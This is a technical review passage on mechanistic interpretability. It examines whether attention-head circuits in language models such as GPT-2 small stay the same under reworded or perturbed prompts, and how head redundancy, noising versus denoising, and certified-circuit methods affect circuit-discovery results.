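Corrupted text can change what a head does simply by disrupting it, which makes the change hard to interpret. Rewording a prompt while keeping it well formed avoids much of this problem. It also tests whether behaviour survives a perturbation because the same heads keep doing the same jobs. If so, a circuit found on one kind of prompt should also account for the model's behaviour on another.

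### Repeating the right answer in the IOI task

The IOI circuit discards the repeated name, a method that works only if just one name occurs twice. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* tests the circuit on prompts where this method cannot work. The "DoubleIO" prompts, like one of Wang and colleagues' own tests, insert an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", so discarding repeated names leaves neither name. The "TripleIO" prompts add "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times and a circuit that discarded the most repeated name would answer John.

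GPT-2 small still preferred Mary on average. The researchers generated 200 prompts of each kind and measured the logit difference in the full model and in the 26-head circuit alone, with everything else mean-ablated. They also tested a version of the circuit with some extra connections:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with extra connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
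| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit should have failed, but it did better than the full model. This counts against it as an explanation of the model, because a circuit should reproduce the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

The cause is the way researchers isolate a circuit. The IOI circuit specifies which heads matter and which words they get their information from. In a standard prompt, the duplicate-token heads matter only at the second "John", so the test keeps the path from that word and replaces the others with averages. In a DoubleIO prompt, one of the replaced paths starts at the second "Mary", so the isolated circuit receives no signal that Mary was repeated and discards John as usual. The researchers call this "S2 Hacking", after the second mention of the subject. It happens only in the isolated circuit, because the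 full model receives the signals for both repeated names.

S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but favours "John" by more than two to one in the isolated circuit. Duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 change in the same direction. But S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the full model still tends to answer "Mary".

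The researchers then repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads. The circuit needed only ten connections beyond the original 110 for DoubleIO and twenty for TripleIO. These added connections carry information from the repeated mentions of "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. They make the circuit worse at the task, because the S-inhibition heads now also reduce the name movers' attention to Mary, but they bring its behavior closer to the full model's. With them, the circuit recovers 77% of the model's logit difference on DoubleIO and 79% on TripleIO. The original circuit recovers 90% on standard prompts, so slightly more of the computation on the new prompts may happen outside the 26 heads.

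The claim that most heads barely change their attention holds for the isolated circuit, where most shifted by less than 0.05. In the full model, several heads shifted more, including the name movers. They could still be performing the same functions, since a name mover that receives a weaker signal to avoid John will attend less to Mary.

It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. It does better when Mary comes first in the prompt, and previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, so the researchers propose that the choice happens in this head. But on the usual account of the circuit, a stronger record of Mary's first mention should help the induction heads mark the name as a repeat, which would lower its score. Either head 2.2 has some other effect, or something else that depends on name order outweighs this lowering. Changing the head's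 attention and observing the effect on the answer would help settle this.

The circuit therefore contains the same heads on the new prompts, but the description of what they compute has to change, because "discard the repeated name" only summarised their behaviour on prompts with one repeated name.

### Different circuits for one copying rule

Conversely, circuits that look different can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model had to continue with the target.

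They found the circuits with ACDC, an automated search that goes through a model's connections and drops those whose loss hardly changes the output. A connection, or edge, is one component reading what another has written. They ran the search on four frequency bands and a mixed control set, three times each with fresh words, in five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits, which they compared by the overlap

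$$J = \frac{\text{edges in both circuits}}{\text{edges in either circuit}} .$$

In the 1.4B model, circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap $J$ of 0.366, while repeated searches within a single band had an overlap of 0.385. For two circuits of equal size, the share of edges in common is $2J/(1+J)$, so these figures correspond to 54% and 56%. Changing the words' frequency altered the circuit hardly more than running the search again, so the low overlap between bands is not good evidence of different mechanisms.

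Bayat Makou and colleagues then checked whether the edges that appeared in only one band had an effect specific to that band. They added these edges to the core of edges common to all five conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. In the 1.4B model, the gain was 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and 73.3 on the others. The same number of random edges added 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on the original band. Adding edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions also closed nearly all of the gap between the core and a full circuit, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable. It seems that several sets of edges can complete the same computation and that the search happens to select one of them. The researchers do not claim to have shown that the model contains several independent routes.

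Circuits found on rare words transferred better to common words than the reverse. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer frequency bands were 92% accurate on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands were only 72% accurate on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The pattern did not hold on a second task, in which the model had to match a verb to its subject.

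A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. To check that theirs could, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, the model had to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer from a memorised table. Six of the models learned both rules and, according to a separate ablation test, used different components for each. Circuits found for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule. When a circuit for one rule was tested on the other rule, it chose the correct answer from two options only 58% of the time. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

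Their swaps of internal states are weaker evidence. In the four larger models, moving the last position's residual stream from one run to another made the model give the donor run's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two runs used equally common words. But in two of those models, the swap was at the last layer, where the stream already holds most of the answer regardless of how the model computed it.

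One real difference between rare and common words was how late the model's prediction settled. When the researchers read off the prediction after every layer, it settled 78 to 90% of the way through the network for rare words, compared with 61 to 72% for common words. The gap grew from about 6% of the network's depth in the smallest model to 29% in the largest. The researchers do not know the cause. The prompts were undamaged and the circuits for rare and common words are largely interchangeable, so a later prediction doesn't imply that late heads have taken over from early ones.

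### Circuits that do not transfer

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that prompts for one task may call on several mechanisms. They varied wording, difficulty and subject matter in four tasks, which gave 32 kinds of prompt, and tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the tasks each could do. For every kind of prompt, they kept the 5% of edges that a gradient-based method ranked highest. They scored a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

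$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)} ,$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $G$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every edge ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model.

They then tested each circuit on related prompts. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the circuit found on those prompts, by more than the score would vary with a different sample of test prompts. The 136 pairs came out as follows:

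| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All tasks | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The results for repeated sequences agree with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues, who studied a similar task. Results differed on the box task, where each prompt listed two to eight objects, each in its own box, and ended with a question about what was in one of the boxes. In one set of variants, the prompts always listed eight objects and differed only in which box the question was about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the eighth box's own circuit. The circuit for the eighth box did work on questions about the first. The overlap between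 circuits also declined steadily with the distance between the two boxes' positions, which looks more like a gradual change in the mix of components than a switch between two mechanisms.

The evidence for several of these failures is weaker than the table suggests. The allowance for chance covers the choice of test prompts but not the variation between repeated searches, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found to be large. When Rai and colleagues split prompts of a single kind in half and found a circuit for each half, the two circuits had an overlap of only 0.58, close to the median of 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way.

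The criterion also counts a higher score as better, even above 1. In one of the seven pairs that failed both ways, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.96 on questions about the third box, while the third box's own circuit scored 1.08. This counts as a failure, although 0.96 is closer to the full model.

The most convincing failures came from replacing the names in IOI with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the labels' own circuit. The circuit for labels scored 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The overlap between the two circuits was 0.30, well below the 0.58 between circuits from two halves of the same data. Transfer failed both ways in all three models, so the computation probably does differ in some way. The repeated word "Person" may let a model find the candidate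 letters by attending to what followed it earlier, which ordinary names don't allow. Yet each circuit recovered more than half of the effect on the other's prompts, so they seem to have much in common.

One of the IOI variants has the same form as DoubleIO, with an extra sentence about Mary. In GPT-2 small, the standard circuit worked on these prompts, but the circuit found on them scored only 0.55 on standard prompts, where the standard circuit scored 0.73. When Rai and colleagues measured each edge's effect by ablating it instead of using gradients, both circuits transferred, with scores of 0.95 and 0.94. This agrees with the finding that the same 26 heads handle both kinds of prompt, and suggests that the gradient-based ranking caused the one-way failure. S2 Hacking should not occur here, because the edges in these circuits are not tied to particular words and the replacement activations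 come from prompts that still repeat "Mary".

Rai and colleagues also show that finding one faithful circuit does not prove that the model uses one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single circuit found on an equal mixture of addition and box prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit found on addition alone scored $-0.17$ on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the edges of the mixed circuit were also in at least one of the separate circuits, so the search had joined the two.

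As a remedy, the researchers propose grouping prompts by which edges matter for each prompt, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping cleanly separated prompts from different tasks and largely separated the variants in the seven pairs that failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones. The researchers treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms.

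### Evidence in a different order

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found that the order of the symbols in a prompt strongly affected which heads they selected. Their prompts for Pythia-410M contained 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 As and a fixed cue. They measured how much raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changed the model's preference for the word "various" over "successful", neither of which was the right answer.

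For each ordering, they searched for a set of at most 12 heads that accounted for this change. Zeroing the heads' outputs at the final position had to shrink the change, and patching in average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs had to reproduce it.

| Order of the symbols | Change in logit difference | Heads selected | Share of the change removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.24 | 1 | 91% |
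| All Cs first | 1.97 | 12 | 66% |
| Alternating | 1.66 | 3 | 92% |
| Random | 3.18 | about 7 | 87% |

These sets explain effects of very different sizes. The model's response was about eight times as large with the Cs first as with the Bs first, so it is not surprising that one head was enough for one order while twelve were not enough for the other.

The unequal sets also complicate the transfer tests. Li and colleagues scored patching by

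$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|} ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the change to reproduce and $\Gamma$ the change that patching produced. The 12 heads from the Cs-first prompts scored 0.96 on the Bs-first prompts, while the single head from the Bs-first prompts scored 0.13 in the other direction. The researchers point out that this compares twelve heads with one. In a separate run with eight heads per ordering, the scores still ranged from $-0.84$ to 0.89, so the number of heads is not the whole explanation.

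However, part of this range could come from dividing by $\Delta$. In the original run, the heads from the random ordering scored $-0.91$ on the Bs-first prompts, so patching missed the target by $1.91 \times 0.24$, or about 0.46 logits. The same miss on the Cs-first prompts would have scored $1 - 0.46/1.97$, or 0.77. The most negative scores in that run all came from the ordering with the smallest effect.

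Some of the heads' influence carried over to a different kind of prompt. Li and colleagues gave the model 16 short reports, some saying that an item was open and others that it was closed, and asked whether one state had more support. Removing eight heads chosen only on symbol prompts with yes/no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing heads chosen on the report task itself lowered it by 15.2 points, and removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8. The experiment cannot distinguish whether the heads that affect both tasks weigh evidence or only help to write "yes" and "no". The results are good evidence that the order of evidence changes which heads have the most influence at the end of the prompt, but they are not enough to show that each order has its own mechanism.

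### A changed answer mistaken for corruption

An informal experiment from April 2026 seems to show a layer becoming essential when the input is corrupted. The prompt for Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model with 24 layers, said that a man has four fruits, "Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango". It ended with an unfinished count of them, "1 Peach 1 Orange 1 Grape and 1", which the model had to complete with "Mango". The version labelled as corrupted changed the second item of the count to "1 Mango", which makes "Orange" the missing fruit.

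The table gives Mango's logit minus Orange's, before and after the experimenter zeroed all 16 attention heads of layer 12. The value of 8.66 is calculated from the reported 92.6% of the original difference.

| Prompt | Intact model | Layer 12 attention removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mango is missing | +9.35 | +8.66 |
| Orange is missing | −10.72 | +0.08 |

Removing layer 12 in the second run eliminated the preference. This conflicts with the experimenter's conclusion that layer 12 is redundant on a clean prompt and becomes necessary when corruption disables the other paths. If that were so, the other paths in the second run would already carry the corrupted answer, Orange, and removing layer 12 should have left a preference for Orange.

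An explanation that fits better is that the two prompts differ in which methods give the right answer, although this is inferred from one pair of prompts and nobody has tested it. The model answered both correctly, since Orange is the missing fruit in the second. When Mango is missing, the model can copy the original list in order, where "Mango" follows "Grape and". When Orange is missing, copying still gives "Mango", which the count already includes, so the model has to work out which fruit is absent. If layer 12 helps with that step, removing it should do little harm when Mango is missing and a lot when Orange is.

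Copying alone cannot explain this result, because without layer 12 the two fruits were level on the second prompt, with no clear preference for Mango. Copying may be weaker when the fruits are counted out of their original order, or other layers may also lower the score of a fruit already counted.

Some evidence also supports redundancy on the first prompt. When the experimenter copied layer 12's attention output from the Mango prompt into the Orange prompt, the logit difference rose to about +5.3, compared with +0.08 when the layer wrote nothing. If both interventions covered the same positions, that output favours Mango by about 5 logits in the second prompt, yet removing it from the first lowered the logit difference by only 0.7. Something else can evidently supply most of that effect in the first prompt, and copying the list is an obvious candidate. On this account, the redundancy is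 real but disappears in the second prompt because the two methods no longer give the same answer.

The experimenter also found that patching either head 4 or head 9 of layer 12 alone recovered 17.2% of the difference, while patching both recovered 74.8%. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so one cannot use the other's output, as the experimenter suggests it does. The extra effect must arise later, where other components take both outputs as input.

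Crossing the order of the list with the missing fruit would test the copying explanation:

| Original list | Fruits counted | Right answer | Copying in order gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach, Orange, Grape, Mango | Peach, Orange, Grape | Mango | Mango |
| Peach, Orange, Grape, Mango | Peach, Mango, Grape | Orange | Mango |
| Peach, Mango, Grape, Orange | Peach, Mango, Grape | Orange | Orange |
| Peach, Mango, Grape, Orange | Peach, Orange, Grape | Mango | Orange |

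If copying explains the result, removing layer 12 should seriously impair performance in the second and fourth rows and have little effect in the others, whichever fruit is missing. The test would need many sets of fruits and should record the two logits separately, because a difference near zero could mean the model now prefers a third word. Testing the experimenter's own explanation would require a corruption that keeps the answer the same, such as misspelling "Peach" in the first row. If layer 12 became necessary there too, that would be evidence that damaging the prompt reduces redundancy.

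### When a changed head list means a changed computation

Circuit searches are noisy, so a difference between two lists of heads or edges matters only if it is clearly larger than the difference between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt. The circuits for names and letter labels meet this condition, but those for rare and common words barely do.

The circuits also have to fail on each other's prompts. They should be similar in size, and the failure should be large in both logits and a normalised score and should persist when researchers find the edges by another method. The transformers trained on two rules are a clear case, with almost no useful transfer between the rules. None of the experiments on pretrained models comes close to this within a single task. The name and label circuits are the best candidates, but even they are partly interchangeable.

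Showing that some heads have taken over from others requires still more evidence. The new heads should matter little on the original prompt and more on the changed one, where the old heads should matter less. On the IOI prompts with repeated names, the search found no such heads. Instead, different information reached the existing heads.

Finding the same list of heads for two prompts also does not prove that the computation is unchanged. Merullo and colleagues found that IOI and the task of naming an object's colour share about 78% of their heads in GPT-2 medium. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite work on IOI in which a name mover kept its role but carried different internal signals for different sentence templates. To detect such a change, researchers have to compare what each head reads and writes on the two prompts, even for heads on both lists.

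## How to test a circuit when heads can stand in for one another

Redundancy distorts most methods for finding and comparing circuits. In the earlier two-head example, removing one head at a time made both the main head and its backup look useless. A search that relies on single ablations can therefore miss one or both.

The resulting circuit may still match the model on clean prompts. Suppose heads $A_1$ and $A_2$ can each produce the right answer alone, and the circuit contains only $A_1$. The circuit and the full model both answer correctly, but if a researcher removes $A_1$ from both, the circuit fails while the model still answers correctly using $A_2$. Wang and colleagues therefore call a circuit complete only if it still behaves like the model when the same heads are removed from both.

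Checking every possible loss would take far too long. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead remove the whole circuit from the model as a shortcut and measure how badly the model performs without it. In the example above, the model would still answer correctly, so the circuit must be incomplete.

A lenient evaluation can hide such gaps. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same circuits first with only the connections the search had selected, and then with every outgoing connection from the circuits' components. Keeping all outgoing connections raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

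### AND, OR and ADDER relations

Chen and colleagues sort the ways in which heads combine into three relations. In an AND relation, a later component needs the signals of both heads. In an OR relation either signal is enough, and in an ADDER relation each head adds its own share. They built all three in a tiny one-layer transformer, which gave these outputs:

| Heads present | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
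| $A_1$ and $A_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| $A_1$ only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_2$ only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising, or patching from a corrupted run into a clean one, starts from the top row and removes one head. The AND output falls to 0 whichever head is removed, while the OR output stays at 1. Denoising, the reverse, starts from the bottom row and restores one head. The OR output then rises to 1, while the AND output stays at 0. The ADDER output changes in both cases.

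Some searches score each connection separately, with all the others in place. Greedy searches such as ACDC discard connections as they go. If a greedy noising search on the OR relation tests $A_1$ first, the output doesn't change, so the search discards $A_1$ permanently. Noising $A_2$ then makes the output collapse, so the search keeps $A_2$. In the reverse order, it would have kept $A_1$ instead.

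| Search | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, separate scores | finds both | misses both | finds both |
| Noising, greedy | finds both | misses the head it tests first | finds both |
| Denoising, separate scores | misses both | finds both | finds both |
| Denoising, greedy | misses the head it tests first | finds both | finds both |

Most published searches use noising, so they tend to miss redundant heads. Chen and colleagues use both noising and denoising. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do.

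They tested this on GPT-2 small with three tasks and three search methods, at sizes from 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuit hurt the model more than removing an ordinary circuit of the same size. Repeated searches also agreed more closely. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, the average difference between two runs shrank by about 22 connections with ACDC and about 90 with a search that learns which connections to keep. As Chen and colleagues concede, the combined circuits did not match the model noticeably better on clean prompts, because a circuit needs only one head from each OR relation to match the model there.

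In the IOI circuit, OR relations mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND relations joined heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needs both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. These labels are approximate because an additive connection that is narrowly excluded from one search's results gets labeled AND or OR. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of the three relations, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections, so the counts are weak evidence of how redundant the model is.

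Denoising will not find every backup either. The truth table assumes that both heads write something on the clean run. A fully dormant backup writes nothing there, so it has no clean output to copy into a corrupted run. Finding it still requires removing heads together, as in conditional co-ablation.

### Interaction terms in patching

The gap between noising and denoising is itself informative. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat it as an interaction between a head and the rest of the model. Let $Y_{rh}$ be the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on prompt $r$ and the head has its output from prompt $h$, with 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

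$$\text{noising} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad \text{denoising} = Y_{01} - Y_{00},$$

$$\text{interaction} = \text{noising} - \text{denoising} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00} .$$

In the truth table, the interaction for either head is $+1$ under AND, $-1$ under OR and 0 under ADDER. For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction equals $\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$, where $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output when the prompt changes, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the downstream computation. If that computation is linear, the interaction is zero.

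They measured it in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Name mover 9.9 had a denoising effect of 2.58 logits and a noising effect of only 0.29, so its interaction was $-2.28$. The two methods ranked the model's 144 heads very differently:

| Heads | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 1 | 12 |
| The four backups most like name movers | 4–12 | 15–128 |
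| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 19–139 | 2–26 |

The early heads do badly under denoising because a signal that John is repeated is of little use in a run whose prompt does not mention John. Copy suppression probably contributes to the large interaction for 9.9. On the clean prompt, corrupting 9.9 also makes the negative name movers suppress Mary less. On the corrupted prompt, they have no "Mary" to attend to, so they don't cancel what 9.9 adds. A negative interaction can therefore come from reduced suppression as well as from spare heads.

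The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects both how well noising and denoising agree and which heads rank highly. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. When it swapped the two names instead, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92. But the swap also dropped all four induction heads from the top 26, including head 5.5, which had ranked second by noising. This is presumably because the repeated name stays in the same position.

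Vaidyanathan and colleagues also looked at Tracr models, which researchers compile from known programs and use to check circuit searches. The interaction was effectively zero throughout 99 of 129 programs, so a search can do well on those models without being tested on the interactions that occur in real ones.

The drop from removing two groups of heads together equals the sum of their separate drops plus a cross-interaction, which is positive for an OR pair and negative for an AND pair. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate-token, previous-token or induction head had a negative cross-interaction, as expected for heads that work in sequence.

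More surprisingly, only some of the backup name movers mattered more once the name movers were gone. Removing head 10.2 hurt the answer by 0.05 logits in the intact model and by 0.31 without the name movers, as expected of a partly active spare. Head 11.2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. But 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, hardly changed, with cross-interactions of at most 0.02. Ahmad and colleagues had also found almost no response in 10.1 and 10.10. These three heads seem to share the work on every run rather than take it over after a loss, so the name "backup" is misleading for them.

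A head's contribution can even change sign depending on the state of the rest of the model. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by about 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and nearly half a million triples, so testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, and researchers need a hypothesis about which heads to remove together.

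### When gradients and ablations disagree

Gradients take much less compute than ablations, and many methods use them to rank heads. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared one such ranking with single ablations in small transformers with four layers, each containing four heads and an MLP. Ye trained the models to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. The gradient score was the size of the loss gradient on a component's weights. The ablation score was the accuracy lost when Ye replaced the component's output with its average.

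For reversal, the rank correlation between the two scores averaged 0.72 over nine training runs. For sorting, it averaged 0.27 over ten runs and was $-0.18$ in one of them. The errors followed a pattern by layer. Each model had 20 components, and over the ten sorting runs the gradient score ranked 21 heads in the second layer at least six places too high and 17 heads in the last layer at least six places too low.

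Ye attributes this to redundancy among the overrated components. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye reports this as a fourteenfold difference, but the sum of the separate losses is a fairer baseline than their average. There were about 3.5 overrated heads per run, so if Ye removed all of them, the separate losses add up to about 11 points and the joint loss is roughly four times as large. The joint loss ranged from 10 to 73 points across runs.

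These figures are arguably stronger evidence against the ablation ranking than against the gradients. The early heads looked unimportant only because Ye removed them one at a time. When Ye removed the two most overrated components from the sorting models, accuracy fell by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most underrated. Depth also contributes, because gradients were about three times as large in the second layer as in the last. The result concerns gradients on weights, whereas the method Chen and colleagues tested uses gradients on activations and tends to miss redundant heads instead of overrating them.

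### Guarantees for perturbed inputs

All these tests use a finite set of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for circuits that provably match the network on every input in a region. Let $f_G$ be the full network and $f_C$ the circuit, with the components outside it, $\bar{C}$, fixed at chosen values $\alpha$. The circuit is input-robust if

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \lVert z - x_j \rVert \le \epsilon ,$$

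for each sample input $x_j$. In their image experiments, $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel may move and $\delta$ how far the outputs may differ.

To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the network into one larger network that feeds the same input to both. A verifier, a program that bounds a network's output over a whole region, then checks the difference between the two outputs. Their search removes components one at a time and accepts a removal only if the verifier confirms the bound.

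| Image task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuit: average size | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Certified circuit: average size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

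The certified circuits are robust by construction and only slightly larger than the ordinary ones. Many of the ordinary circuits' failures were probably changes in a score that left the answer the same. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the digit circuits keep the right class ahead by half its original margin, 73% of the ordinary ones passed.

They also certified circuits against changes in the values that replace the missing components, which is more relevant to redundancy. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits they had found with zero or mean ablation, depending on the task, held up over the whole range of replacement values.

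In one of their theoretical examples, a network computes $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are always equal. Removing either $v_1$ or $v_2$ changes the output, but removing both does not, so a search that removes one component at a time keeps both even though together they contribute nothing. An attention head would form such a pair with a later head that fully suppressed its output.

This setting is very different from misspelled text in a large language model. The networks have between 8 and 72 components, and the pixel changes are almost invisible. Larger changes soon make the guarantee useless. When Hadad and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ on the digit task from 0.01 to 0.05, the certified circuit needed 29 of the 31 neurons on average. A typo changes whole tokens, so the misspelled prompt does not lie in a small region around the clean one. Hadad and colleagues also say that verifying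 transformers remains a major challenge.

### Guarantees for a changed set of examples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify that a search would select the same components if some of its examples changed. They delete each example with probability $p$, run the search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the search selects it in reliably more than a share $\tau$ of the runs. If the runs do not clearly favour either including or excluding it, it stays out. With 99.9% confidence, the firm decisions then survive any

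$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or replacements of examples. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $p = 0.95$, the values they used for the standard IOI test, $r$ is 9. On a harder version of IOI they deleted 99% of the examples and reached an $r$ of 42, but with 100 prompts to start from, each search then had one prompt on average.

The method scales to GPT-2 small. On new IOI prompts of the original kind, the certified circuit was 100% accurate with 13% of the model's connections, while the ordinary circuit needed 30%. Anani and colleagues also tested prompts with distracting clauses added. On the harder version, the full model was right 79% of the time, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified circuit 91%. Outperforming the full model is good if the aim is a small, accurate network, but it is a warning sign if the aim is to explain the model,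 because a circuit that avoids the model's mistakes is not doing quite what the model does.

For image models, they repeated the search on four sets of unusual or degraded pictures. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with the originals than ordinary circuits did, although on one set the overlap varied widely for both. Their accuracy figures for images are harder to interpret because they scored each class's circuit only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On one set, the full model's accuracy was 7% and the certified circuits' was 94%.

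A stable circuit can also be incomplete. If the search misses a backup head every time, every vote will be to exclude it. If the search picks one of two interchangeable heads depending on the examples, each may get about half the votes, and the certified circuit will contain neither. The guarantee applies when a few prompts are replaced with misspelled versions before the search, but it doesn't ensure that the finished circuit works on misspelled prompts.

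### A protocol for claiming that work has moved

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a misspelling moves work from head A to head B. The evidence so far suggests these steps:

1. Choose the heads and the measure on one set of prompts, then test them on held-out prompts with other names and sentence patterns. Repeat the search on fresh prompts of the same kind to see how much its results vary by chance.
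2. Use matched controls. For a misspelling, this means correctly spelled text that splits into as many tokens. For an ablation, it means many random heads from similar layers whose removal does similar damage. If the claim compares separately trained models, it means several seeds of each.
3. Remove A, B and both together, on clean and misspelled prompts.
4. Repeat this with mean and resample ablation, and try denoising as well as noising. Record the logits of the right and wrong answers separately, hold the normalisation scale fixed, and report the dose where a partner prompt with the opposite answer exists.
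5. Freeze B at its clean output while the model reads the misspelled prompt. If B's response was helping, the logit difference should fall. When the misspelling changes the number of tokens, this works only at positions that both prompts share, such as the final word.

Invented numbers show how to read the third step. Each entry is the drop in the logit difference:

| Removed | Clean prompt | Misspelled: work has moved | Misspelled: nothing has changed | Misspelled: B has stopped working |
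|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A and B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

If the misspelling has shifted work from head A to head B, removing B starts to hurt the model's performance and removing A does not. If the misspelling has disabled B instead, removing A hurts performance much more than it did without the misspelling, even though A's own behavior may not have changed.
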